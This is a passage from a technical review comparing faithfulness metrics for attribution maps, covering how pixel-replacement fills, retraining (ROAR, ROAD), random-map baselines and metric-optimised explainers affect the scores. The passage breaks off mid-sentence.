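Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of this disagreement is about what an explanation claims. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, but an attribution map's numbers can be read in several ways. People therefore have to choose a metric based on how they will use the map.

The four-patch example supports this view, since its scores are free of noise and map B is good at single removals, map C at putting the most damaging pair first, and map A at fitting the drops for all the pairs.

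*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* similarly argues that attribution methods can have different goals. In its example, removing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients changed the model's output more than using the single-pixel occlusion ranking, once about 20 pixels were gone. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attribution methods is correct. Barr and colleagues suggest that the right faithfulness metric may depend on context, as the right accuracy metric does.

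Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to show how an explanation's use can settle the choice. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where the application fell short, so an applicant who only just qualifies is a sensible reference.

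But the purpose doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one then makes no difference, as with redundant patches, so both score zero.

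Any formula measures something, even a badly designed one. This weakens their argument that, because their framework reproduces each metric exactly, the metrics differ in what they measure and not just in how well they measure it. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa et al., 2025) gives an example from graph neural networks, which process items connected by links. Several common metrics delete all or a random part of the links that an explanation marks as important. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these scores don't depend on how many irrelevant links the explanation includes. In their experiment, expanding the explanation from the top 30% of links to the top 90% changed one such score from 18 to 21, while their corrected metric fell from 54 to 34. Calling the first metric a different specification would be too generous, because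 a user has no reason to want an explanation padded with irrelevant links.

Other researchers treat faithfulness as one property that metrics measure with varying success. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v),$$

the probability that the metric ranks $u$ above $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. This makes sense if $v$ consists of random numbers, since a useful explanation should beat those under any reasonable claim. It can't settle the choice between maps A and B until someone decides which removals matter.

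Still, some disagreement on photographs is probably error. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the fill value. A doctor asking why a model flagged a scan doesn't usually want to know how it would react to grey squares, so fills that do less damage are worth developing. But a better fill couldn't make the metrics agree on the four-patch image, which has no such damage. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the fill belongs to the claim or to the measurement procedure. The reference is clearly part of the claim in the credit case, whereas black or grey is mostly a convenience for photographs.

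In their work on tumour images, Akter et al. (2026) treat removal-based scores as complementary evidence that depends on the test procedure (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*).

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, conclude that current metrics are too unreliable for real use. They tested four metrics on decision trees, whose explanations they considered perfect, and none consistently gave perfect scores. But they expected a perfect explanation to score 1 on both Faithfulness Correlation and a version of AOPC. The highest achievable score on both metrics depends on the model, so a score below 1 does not by itself show that a metric is wrong.

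Azzolin and colleagues also question whether faithfulness is always worth optimising. They prove that perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative for graph networks that keep different inputs distinct internally. Every link within reach can affect such a network's output, so a perfectly faithful explanation has to include all of them. The result covers only perfect faithfulness in this type of network, so it doesn't show that scores for partly faithful image maps are meaningless.

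Miró-Nicolau and colleagues raise a stronger objection about classifiers with a catch-all class, such as "no disease". Removing parts of a healthy scan may leave the model just as confident that it is healthy. If the model's output doesn't change at all, none of the three metrics can tell a good map from a bad one. Testing a different claim wouldn't help, because the removals provide no evidence about what the model used.

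## Experiments on what replaces the removed pixels

Pixel Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo all run the model on altered photographs, which can be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The score drop for a set $S$ of replaced pixels then has two parts,

$$\Delta(S)=E(S)+D(S),$$

where $E(S)$ is the effect of the lost evidence and $D(S)$ is the effect of the damage. All three metrics use only the total.

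The three metrics replace different amounts of the image. A full Pixel Flipping run has replaced every pixel by the end, and on average half of the image is missing during the run. SaCo with ten groups replaces 10% of the image at a time. Faithfulness Correlation replaces a fixed share, which is 0.4% of a photograph's pixels with the defaults in Quantus and 20% in DEEL's version.

Replacing even a small share of the pixels can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier with 84.5% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They ranked the pixels using SmoothGrad, which here averaged Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies of the image. Replacing the top 10% of pixels with the mean colour cut accuracy to 44%, while filling them from their neighbours cut it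 only to 68%. Part of that gap may exist because the neighbours restored some of the removed evidence. The result is still relevant to SaCo, which also replaces a tenth of the image with a mean colour in each test.

The bias arises because replacing different sets of the same number of pixels can do different amounts of damage. Damage that depended only on the number of pixels would hardly matter, since it would lower every map's Pixel Flipping curve by the same amount at each step, add a constant to every drop in Faithfulness Correlation, and leave the order of the drops in SaCo unchanged. Suppose instead that SaCo's top group is a compact region with $E=0.30$ and $D=0.05$, and a lower group consists of scattered pixels with $E=0.10$ and $D=0.30$. The drops are 0.35 and 0.40, so SaCo counts the pair as wrongly ordered even though the top group contained more evidence.

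Faithfulness Correlation is probably the least affected by this bias, because the random pixel sets it uses all have about the same shape. Differences in damage between sets then act mostly as noise and lower every map's score. But a black fill changes bright pixels more than dark ones, so a map that highlights bright pixels could still benefit.

### Scattered pixels do more damage than compact regions

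Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran Pixel Flipping on the VGG-16 classifier with ImageNet validation images, replacing the removed pixels once with zeros and once with random noise. They compared six attribution methods with a random removal order. At first, the random order lowered the class score faster than Grad-CAM's order did, but this advantage faded as more pixels were removed.

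The three best methods were plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Their top-ranked pixels are scattered over the image, like randomly chosen pixels, whereas Grad-CAM's form a connected region. Wang and Wang suspected that isolated holes disrupt the model more than one large hole does. To test this, they took the top $N$ pixels of a Grad-CAM map, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000 out of 50,176, and removed $n$ of them at random. On average, a fraction $n/N$ of the removed pixels are also in Grad-CAM's top $n$.

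This mixture lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's order or a fully random one. Its lead over Grad-CAM was largest when about half of the $N$ pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM's order would have removed only half of those same pixels by then. So replacing half of the top-ranked pixels with lower-ranked ones improved the Pixel Flipping score, as long as the removed pixels were scattered.

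The experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because removing scattered pixels from a larger region also touches more of the object. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't vary how isolated the pixels were without changing the area. Still, the result makes it hard to interpret a Pixel Flipping comparison between a grainy map and a smooth one. It may also explain why a map of random numbers did so well on Wu and colleagues' photograph of a linnet.

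### Retraining the model on damaged images

One remedy is to make the damaged images familiar to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
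3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the map's favour.

In their control experiment, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on such altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the images, and the late steps of a Pixel Flipping run largely measure the original network's inability to use it.

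ROAR also changed the results for well-known methods. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels when the model was not retrained, but after retraining they did no better than a random ranking, and usually worse, on ImageNet and on datasets of food and birds. Only two techniques clearly beat the random ranking. Both combine maps from noisy copies of the image, one by averaging the squared scores and the other by taking their variance.

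The procedure requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 attribution methods on three datasets at five removal levels, and also ran a version that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. That made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) limited its ROAR test to CIFAR-10 because of the computation required.

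A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on using generated images as reference points, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For the classifier that recognises elephants by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass, and ROAR removes it from every training image. The new network learns to recognise the elephant itself, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score.

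Hooker and colleagues concede that the model is a different one and that redundancy can hide importance. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original model too. For support they use artificial data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features began to go.

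They count this as a success for ROAR, but the example arguably supports the objection. All 16 features contain the same noise $\eta$. A least-squares model fitted to these data gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because it can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model depended on those 12 features, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected this. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR therefore correctly identifies which features are informative in the data, but misjudges which ones the original model used.

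Wang and Wang raise a separate problem with using accuracy to judge a map that explains the score of one class, since accuracy depends on how the scores of different classes compare. If the pixel that contributes most to the "elephant" score contributes just as much to the "rhinoceros" score, removing it lowers both scores without changing the classification.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing the method's maps closed the gap. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that blurry masks were consistently associated with good ROAR results on three datasets. They also improved ROAR scores by processing finished maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, so they conclude that a better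 ROAR rank is not by itself evidence of a more informative map.

That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't prove that the higher scores were wrong. Reversing an upside-down ranking also adds no information, yet it makes the map much more accurate. Smoothing might similarly remove noise from a ranking. A stronger reason to doubt the scores is that a network can learn to fill in isolated holes from the neighbouring pixels, but not a large hole. Retraining would then replace Pixel Flipping's preference for scattered pixels with a preference for compact regions.

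### The shape of the removed region gives away the class

None of this explains why Integrated Gradients did worse than random numbers on ROAR. Rong and colleagues offer a plausible reason. If a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good map leads ROAR to remove the object, leaving a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network learns to predict the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map scores badly. Random maps avoid this problem because their holes don't reveal the class.

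Their analysis uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the altered image, and $M$ the mask, which records which pixels are missing. What a retrained network can learn about the class is

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term is the information the altered image gives about the class when the mask is already known. ROAR is supposed to measure only this term. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask would add when the altered image is already known. If the fill is a fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the altered image, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

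Rong and colleagues tested both parts of this argument on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy with SmoothGrad masks, compared with about 85% for a network trained on whole images. A second, small network predicted which pixels of an altered image had been filled in, and it made almost no errors when the fill was the mean colour.

The remedy is a fill that hides the mask. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours,

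$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\left(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\right)+\tfrac1{12}\left(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\right).$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, a computer solves their equations together as a system. Adding a little random noise to the result keeps a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact dependence on their neighbours.

With this fill, retraining made much less difference. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and called the resulting method ROAD, "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

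They also report that the two removal orders agree better, and the table gives the rank correlation between them for eight attribution methods. The third fill comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to generate realistic content for the gaps. Food-101 contains larger photographs of dishes.

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
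|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy linear fill improved agreement a lot. On Food-101, it helped only with retraining. Without retraining, which is the setting ROAD uses, agreement on Food-101 fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the methods' curves lay close together. They may be right, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods has a standard deviation of 0.38, although they combined rankings from several removal levels. If so, the gains on CIFAR-10 are also less certain.

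The GAN results also fit the theory poorly. The GAN's fills hid the mask best on CIFAR-10, but without retraining they gave the worst agreement between the two orders on both datasets. The theory describes a network that has learned to extract information from masks, which requires retraining. Leakage therefore mainly affects ROAR. It can affect the three metrics in this report only if the shape of a hole resembles the object, as an elephant-shaped grey patch does. The two orders can also disagree without any artefact, as the four-patch image showed, and Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement is desirable.

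### Measuring how much a fill disturbs the model

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, directly measure how much the fill disturbs the model's prediction. They remove parts of an image in random order, record the probability of the originally predicted class, and take the area under the curve. They call the average area over random orders the R-OMS (reference out-of-model-scope) score, which is the Pixel Flipping area of a random map. A high score means that the fill leaves the prediction mostly intact.

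The experiments compared five fills: the dataset's mean colour, a colour drawn from the image, content from a random training image, simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The choice of fill changed R-OMS the most, by 0.188 on the paper's measure of spread. The number of pieces changed it by 0.074, the model by 0.055 and the shape of the pieces by 0.037.

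These scores are hard to predict from how the altered images look. Pieces of real training photographs are natural content, but they gave low scores, apparently because they conflict with the rest of the image. Mean-colour patches look unnatural, yet one ResNet-50's confidence stayed high even when they covered much of the image. That model had been trained on heavily altered images, and a standard ResNet-50 performed much worse. The effect of replacing pixels therefore depends partly on the model, which is another reason not to compare raw Pixel Flipping scores between models.

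A high R-OMS score doesn't always mean a good fill, though. A fill that put the original pixels back would score highest, but it would test nothing because the image wouldn't change. Inpainting comes closer to this than a grey square does, since it can restore a missing ear from the rest of the head.

Blücher and colleagues then ran Pixel Flipping in 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining the five fills with four piece counts and the two ResNet-50s. They ranked six methods, including a random map. Removing the most relevant pieces first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. In set-ups with low R-OMS, the random map ranked above established methods.

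The explanation starts from the random map's area, $R$. When the most relevant pieces are removed first, a good map lowers the area below $R$, by at most $R$ because an area can't be negative. When the least relevant pieces are removed first, a good map raises the area above $R$, by at most $1-R$. With a harsh fill and $R=0.2$, the first test therefore has little room to separate good maps from random ones, and the second has plenty. A gentle fill reverses this. The measured differences between methods followed this pattern closely, with correlations with $R$ of 0.88 for the first order and −0.92 for the second.

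They therefore add the two gains, which they name the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=(R-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}})+(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}}-R)=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}}.$$

This measure is the difference between the two areas that some other studies already report. With it, the 40 set-ups produced 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 when the two removal orders were scored separately.

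The rankings are probably steadier because the removal order that leaves more room for scores to vary produces larger differences between maps and so dominates the sum. Subtracting $R$ can't be the reason, since $R$ is the same for every map in a given set-up. This is a good reason to report the combined score when the fill is crude, but the ranking could still be wrong. For example, a bias toward scattered pixels could be present in all 40 set-ups.

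### Generated fills and dropped patches

The diffusion model had the highest R-OMS scores of the five fills on both ResNets. However, using a generator takes extra computation, because it has to fill in every altered image. Generators can also add details that weren't in the original. In one of Rong and colleagues' examples, the GAN gave a dog new markings, and with 90% of the pixels missing it produced visible artefacts.

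Filling the removed pixels with generated content also changes what the metric measures. If the generator repaints an ear because the rest of the head implies one, the output hardly drops, even if the model relies on the ear. The metric then measures what the ear adds to its surroundings, whereas with a grey fill it measures the ear's whole contribution plus the effect of the damage the fill does to the image. An attribution map could be accurate about one of these quantities and wrong about the other.

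Vision transformers don't need a fill, because a user can leave some patches out. Blücher and colleagues compared this with the five fills on one transformer and found that the diffusion fill came close to it in R-OMS and produced similar internal activations. They had not expected this and take it as an argument for diffusion fills. For transformers, it is an equally good argument for leaving patches out, which needs no generator. Pixel Flipping and SaCo could both leave patches out if they removed whole patches at a time.

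In experiments on text, the need for a realistic fill depended greatly on the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tested two versions of the language model Gemma-2b on film reviews, and counted a sentence as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow general instructions, 93% to 99% of the sentences were out of distribution when mask symbols replaced the important words, but only 1% to 11% were when another language model wrote the replacements. For the version fine-tuned on the reviews, at most 2.3% were out of distribution with any replacement method.

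Their metric is the share of words that the rewriting model must change to flip the prediction. For the fine-tuned version, with one of three rewriting models, it was 33.5% when words were chosen by gradient size, 44.6% when they were chosen at random and 45.7% with Integrated Gradients. The rankings of methods were consistent across the rewriting models but changed with other replacements. However, the rewriting model is given the target class, so it adds evidence for that class as well as removing evidence for the old one. An early flip therefore shows that the map marks good places to insert new words, which isn't quite the same as marking the words that the prediction relied on.

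### When the method and the metric share a fill

Some attribution methods also replace pixels. If such a method uses the same fill as the metric, the metric tests its map on the same images the map describes. Covert and colleagues' experiment with digits is an extreme case. Each of two Shapley maps scored better than the other when the metric handled missing pixels the way that map's method did.

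Blücher and colleagues found a smaller effect on photographs. When the metric used simple inpainting, Shapley values had a symmetric relevance gain of 0.47 if calculated with the same inpainting and 0.40 if calculated with the mean colour. LRP, which replaces no pixels, had 0.35. Matching the metric's fill therefore raised the Shapley values' gain by 0.07, but they scored above LRP without it. A map from removing one piece at a time scored 0.33, slightly below LRP, even with the same inpainting.

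Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied several attribution methods to a detector of AI-generated photographs. Some of these methods blur connected regions and record the change in output. When the metric's fill was switched from blur to the mean colour, the advantage of these region methods changed sign. The evidence is weak, because the test used an early detector that called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. No map beat a random one on that detector, and small differences can change sign by chance. The check wasn't repeated on the final detector, so its results, where occlusion by blurring was among the leaders, hold only for a metric that also blurs.

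An attribution method can also score poorly when it shares the metric's fill. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) explained VMamba, an image classifier that scans its patches in sequence. They scored the maps by the difference between the two Pixel Flipping areas, measured in logits, and filled removed pixels with the mean colour. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.42 when its reference image was the same mean colour, and 2.54 with four noise images. Averaging over four references may explain part of the gain, but in preliminary tests a single blurred reference scored 2.11 and the mean colour 0.32. For Integrated Gradients, the quality of the reference mattered far more than whether it matched the fill.

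MambaLIFT compares a Mamba network's activations on the image with those on a reference. Its developers tested it against MambaLRP, a version of LRP for Mamba networks, on 1,000 photographs, then repeated the test with a blurred fill in place of the removed pixels. The table shows MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP.

| Fill | Smaller model, 95% interval | Larger model, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.22 to 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
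| Blur | 0.00 to 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.09 |

When the removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, MambaLIFT was significantly better on both models. Kakati and Puhan claim only that, with blur, it was not meaningfully worse on the smaller model and was equivalent on the larger one. They conclude that the advantage depends on what replaces the pixels.

MambaLIFT used noise images as references, so it didn't share the metric's fill. But Kakati and Puhan had chosen its settings from 15 combinations, compared with 5 for MambaLRP, by how well each combination scored under the mean-colour test. They made the choice on a separate set of photographs, which prevents overfitting to particular images but not to the fill. Some of the lead that disappeared under blur may have come from this tuning.

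## Tests of the metrics against random, known and optimised maps

Nobody knows the correct score for an ordinary attribution map, so when metrics disagree, researchers can't tell which one is wrong. They have therefore built test cases where they know beforehand how a map should score. A map of random numbers should score as uninformative, and a map derived from a transparent model should score well. Researchers also optimise maps for the metric itself, to find out whether a map has to be accurate to get a high score.

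### Random maps

Wu and colleagues compared ten published attribution methods with random maps, made by drawing each pixel's score from a uniform distribution. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and averaged each result over three vision transformers. The random maps had SaCo scores near zero on all three datasets, while most of the published methods had positive scores.

The other four metrics in the comparison all removed pixels cumulatively: AOPC, its logarithmic version, the area under the model's accuracy curve, and a run that removed the least relevant pixels first. On these metrics, the random maps did about as well as the published methods and beat some of them, including Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT.

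It is a serious failure when published methods score worse than random maps, but cumulative removal may not be the only cause. When each pixel gets an independent random score, the top-ranked pixels are widely scattered, and Wang and Wang found that scattered holes disrupt a model more than compact ones. The attention-based maps start with one score per patch and are smoothly enlarged to the size of the image, so their top-ranked pixels form compact regions. A better control would assign random scores to the patches and enlarge them in the same way. If those maps still beat published methods, scatter could not explain the result.

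The test also can't show whether scatter biases SaCo, because all ten groups of a random map are equally scattered and the damage is about the same for each. The bias would appear only in a map whose groups differ in shape.

Wu and colleagues did not include Faithfulness Correlation, which would also have averaged zero. A random map $a$ with scores between 0 and 1 is as likely as its mirror image $1-a$. In Faithfulness Correlation, with subsets of size $n$, mirroring turns each sum $\sum_{i\in S}a_i$ into $n-\sum_{i\in S}a_i$, which reverses the sign of the correlation. In SaCo, it reverses the order of the groups, which reverses the sign of the score if no drops are equal. Every score is therefore as likely as its negative, so both metrics average zero. This result follows from comparing attributions with drops and doesn't require removing groups separately.

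Pixel Flipping has no such fixed reference score. Subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve provides one if both use the same fill, but a scattered map could still score better than a compact one when the most relevant pixels are flipped first.

Random maps have an average SaCo score of zero, but their scores on a single image vary widely. With ten groups, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so nearly one random map in ten would score above 0.456 on a given photograph, which is the ImageNet average of TransMM, the best method in the comparison. Wu and colleagues' random map of the linnet scored close to zero, but another random map could easily have scored 0.4 or −0.4.

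A score near zero doesn't identify a map as random either. LRP and Conservative LRP averaged 0.012 and 0.016 on ImageNet, although both derive their maps from the model. In the four-patch image, SaCo gives the Shapley values a score of −0.28, which is below the average for random maps. Faithfulness Correlation gives the occlusion map −0.41 when it removes three patches at a time, which is also below the random average. A metric can therefore pass the random-map test and still score an exact map below the average random map.

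### A model whose rules are known

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used decision trees to obtain maps that they could trust. A decision tree predicts a number through a series of comparisons, each checking whether one pixel is brighter than a threshold. The comparisons made for an image form a path through the tree, so anyone can list the pixels that led to the prediction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave those pixels importance weighted by the impurity criterion used to choose the comparisons, and gave all other pixels zero.

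They trained one tree on each of two collections of 52,000 artificial images, each 128 by 128 pixels. The images contain circles, squares and crosses, and the tree has to predict a number that depends on how many of each shape there are. One collection has a black background and the other has photographs of textures as the background. They kept 2,000 images from each collection for the test and scored the maps with four metrics from Quantus.

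Region Perturbation is the version of AOPC that removes square regions. Faithfulness Estimate removes one region at a time and correlates the attributions with the score drops, so it is the metric in the test most similar to SaCo. SaCo wasn't included. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Metric | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.787 (0.296) | 0.298 (0.340) |
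| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.775 (0.289) | 0.487 (0.353) |
| Region Perturbation | 0.219 (0.181) | 0.233 (0.163) |

The fourth metric, infidelity, should be 0 for a perfect map. It averaged 6 on the black background and 86 million on the textured one.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the lower scores with textures to out-of-distribution inputs. Since a perfect map need not score 1 on these metrics, the averages alone don't show how far each metric is from the correct result. Region Perturbation also depends on the units of the output. If every label were doubled, the tree's output would fall twice as far and the same map would score 0.438.

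The comparison between backgrounds is also confounded. Replacing pixels with black leaves a black background unchanged but usually alters a textured one, so the second test changes much more of each image. It also uses a different tree.

These maps may not be perfect. Consider a tree that first tests pixel $p$. If $p$ is bright, it tests $q$ and predicts 1 if $q$ is bright and 0.5 if it is dark. If $p$ is dark, it tests $r$ and predicts 1 if $r$ is bright and 0 if it is dark. If all three pixels are bright, the path contains $p$ and $q$, and the prediction is 1. Blackening $p$ alone has no effect, because the tree then tests $r$ and still predicts 1. Blackening $p$ and $r$ together lowers the prediction to 0, although the map gives $r$ no credit.

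Even when a model's rules are completely known, it can be unclear which attributions are correct. The path through a decision tree accurately records the tests the tree applied, but Pixel Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo measure how the prediction changes when pixels are replaced. The weights add a further mismatch because they are based on impurity, which is never negative, while replacing a pixel can raise or lower the tree's prediction.

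Faithfulness Correlation's score of 0.787 may also be easier to achieve than it seems. With the Quantus defaults, each draw removes 224 of 16,384 pixels. If a path tests 20 pixels, about three-quarters of the draws contain none of them, so their summed attribution and their score drop are both exactly zero. Those draws all lie at the same point on the plot, and the remaining quarter determines the correlation. In such a test, marking the right pixels affects the score more than getting their relative weights right.

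The experiment provides even weaker evidence about deep networks, because a tree relies on a few scattered pixels and ignores the rest, whereas a network combines weak evidence from many neighbouring pixels and can react to the texture of the fill. A transparent model would be more useful for comparing maps. Researchers could move some of the attribution from pixels on the decision path to irrelevant ones and check whether each metric's score falls. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored only the maps they considered perfect, so their results don't show whether those maps would score better than worse ones.

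### Stability under minor and disruptive changes

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a metric without needing a correct map. It perturbs the input or the model and checks how the metric's scores change. A metric is too noisy if its scores change more than slightly after a minor perturbation, and insensitive if they don't change clearly after a disruptive one.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that Pixel Flipping did best of the ten metrics that Hedström and colleagues tested, though its results weren't perfect. Randomness could easily explain any lead over Faithfulness Correlation, which draws new random sets each time, while Pixel Flipping with a constant fill always gives the same result.

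A useful metric must be stable, but stability doesn't show that it is accurate. For example, the file size of a heatmap is no evidence of faithfulness, yet it would probably pass both requirements, because a small change to the model barely alters the map and a drastic one tends to make it noisier. A Pixel Flipping score that favours scattered pixels can be just as stable.

The verdict also depends on which requirements the tester chooses. Tomsett and colleagues had earlier applied three sanity checks of their own to AOPC and Faithfulness Estimate and judged both unreliable. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say they prefer a model with known rules because of this lack of consensus, but for their own test they must assume that the path weights are the right attributions.

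### An explainer trained for correlation

Optimising a map for a metric tests the metric more harshly, because the search will find any shortcut to a high score. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce attribution maps. The network first learns to imitate maps from existing methods, excluding near-duplicates and the maps that score worst on any of ten faithfulness metrics. Training then shifts towards raising the correlation between summed attributions and score drops over random sets of inputs, which is essentially Faithfulness Correlation.

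DeepFaith was tested on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. It had the best average rank over the ten metrics on every task, though it tied for first on two. Its highest Faithfulness Correlation was 0.961, on a small network that classifies a wholesaler's customers from seven inputs. Eight standard methods scored between 0.07 and 0.19 on that task.

Guo and colleagues base their claim that the maps are better on a theorem. They prove that if one map achieves the best possible correlation for every collection of sets, its ranking is also the best for deletion, insertion and four similar metrics. A single map would then be optimal on all ten metrics.

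Their proof assumes an optimal map, in which removing one set of patches lowers the output at least as much as removing another whenever the first set has at least as much attribution. No map of the four-patch image can meet this condition. Removing patch 4 alone lowers the output more than removing patch 1, and removing patch 3 lowers it more than removing patch 2. A map would therefore need $a_4>a_1$ and $a_3>a_2$, and so $a_3+a_4>a_1+a_2$. But removing patches 3 and 4 lowers the output by only 0.40, while removing patches 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.60, so one redundant pair is enough to rule out an optimal map.

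The score of 0.961 is also hard to interpret, because the comparison with standard methods looks faulty. On the tables, Faithfulness Correlation removed one input at a time, so an occlusion map that uses the same fill and output should score exactly 1. Guo and colleagues report 0.168 for occlusion.

The other scores on this task are inconsistent too. A map's AOPC and its deletion area should add up to about the original output, which doesn't depend on the map. The sum is between 0.564 and 0.568 for each of the eight standard methods, but 0.915 for DeepFaith. This suggests that DeepFaith's scores come from different examples, outputs or settings. It would also explain why DeepFaith had the best AOPC but the worst deletion area, although both metrics remove the highest-ranked inputs first.

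In an ablation, Guo and colleagues trained the network only to imitate existing maps, without the correlation objective, and it still scored 0.936. Imitating maps that score below 0.2 should not produce such a high score. The gap between 0.961 and the standard methods' scores is therefore not good evidence that the maps are better or that the metric was exploited.

On images, DeepFaith's Faithfulness Correlation was between 0.02 and 0.22. For a transformer that classifies retina scans, it was 0.217. Score-CAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, reached 0.479 on the same model without being trained for the metric.

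In principle, Faithfulness Correlation should be a fairly safe training target. It removes random sets of pixels regardless of the map, so optimising the map can't make the altered images more unusual. If a trained explainer scores higher on new random sets, the sums of its attributions better predict how much the model's output drops when sets of that size are removed. Those drops may still be partly caused by the values that replace the removed pixels.

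### High insertion scores from the shape of the mask

Insertion gives the map much more freedom, since its ranking determines every image in the test. Zhang and McMillan (2025) exploit this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* with Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which searches for five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. EQO adjusts the masks by gradient steps to maximise the model's output for the explained class, then averages them into an attribution map.

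To examine how the model reaches these high outputs, Zhang and McMillan look at its last block of features. On the original image, they switch off one feature channel at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability most, until the probability has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off and calculate

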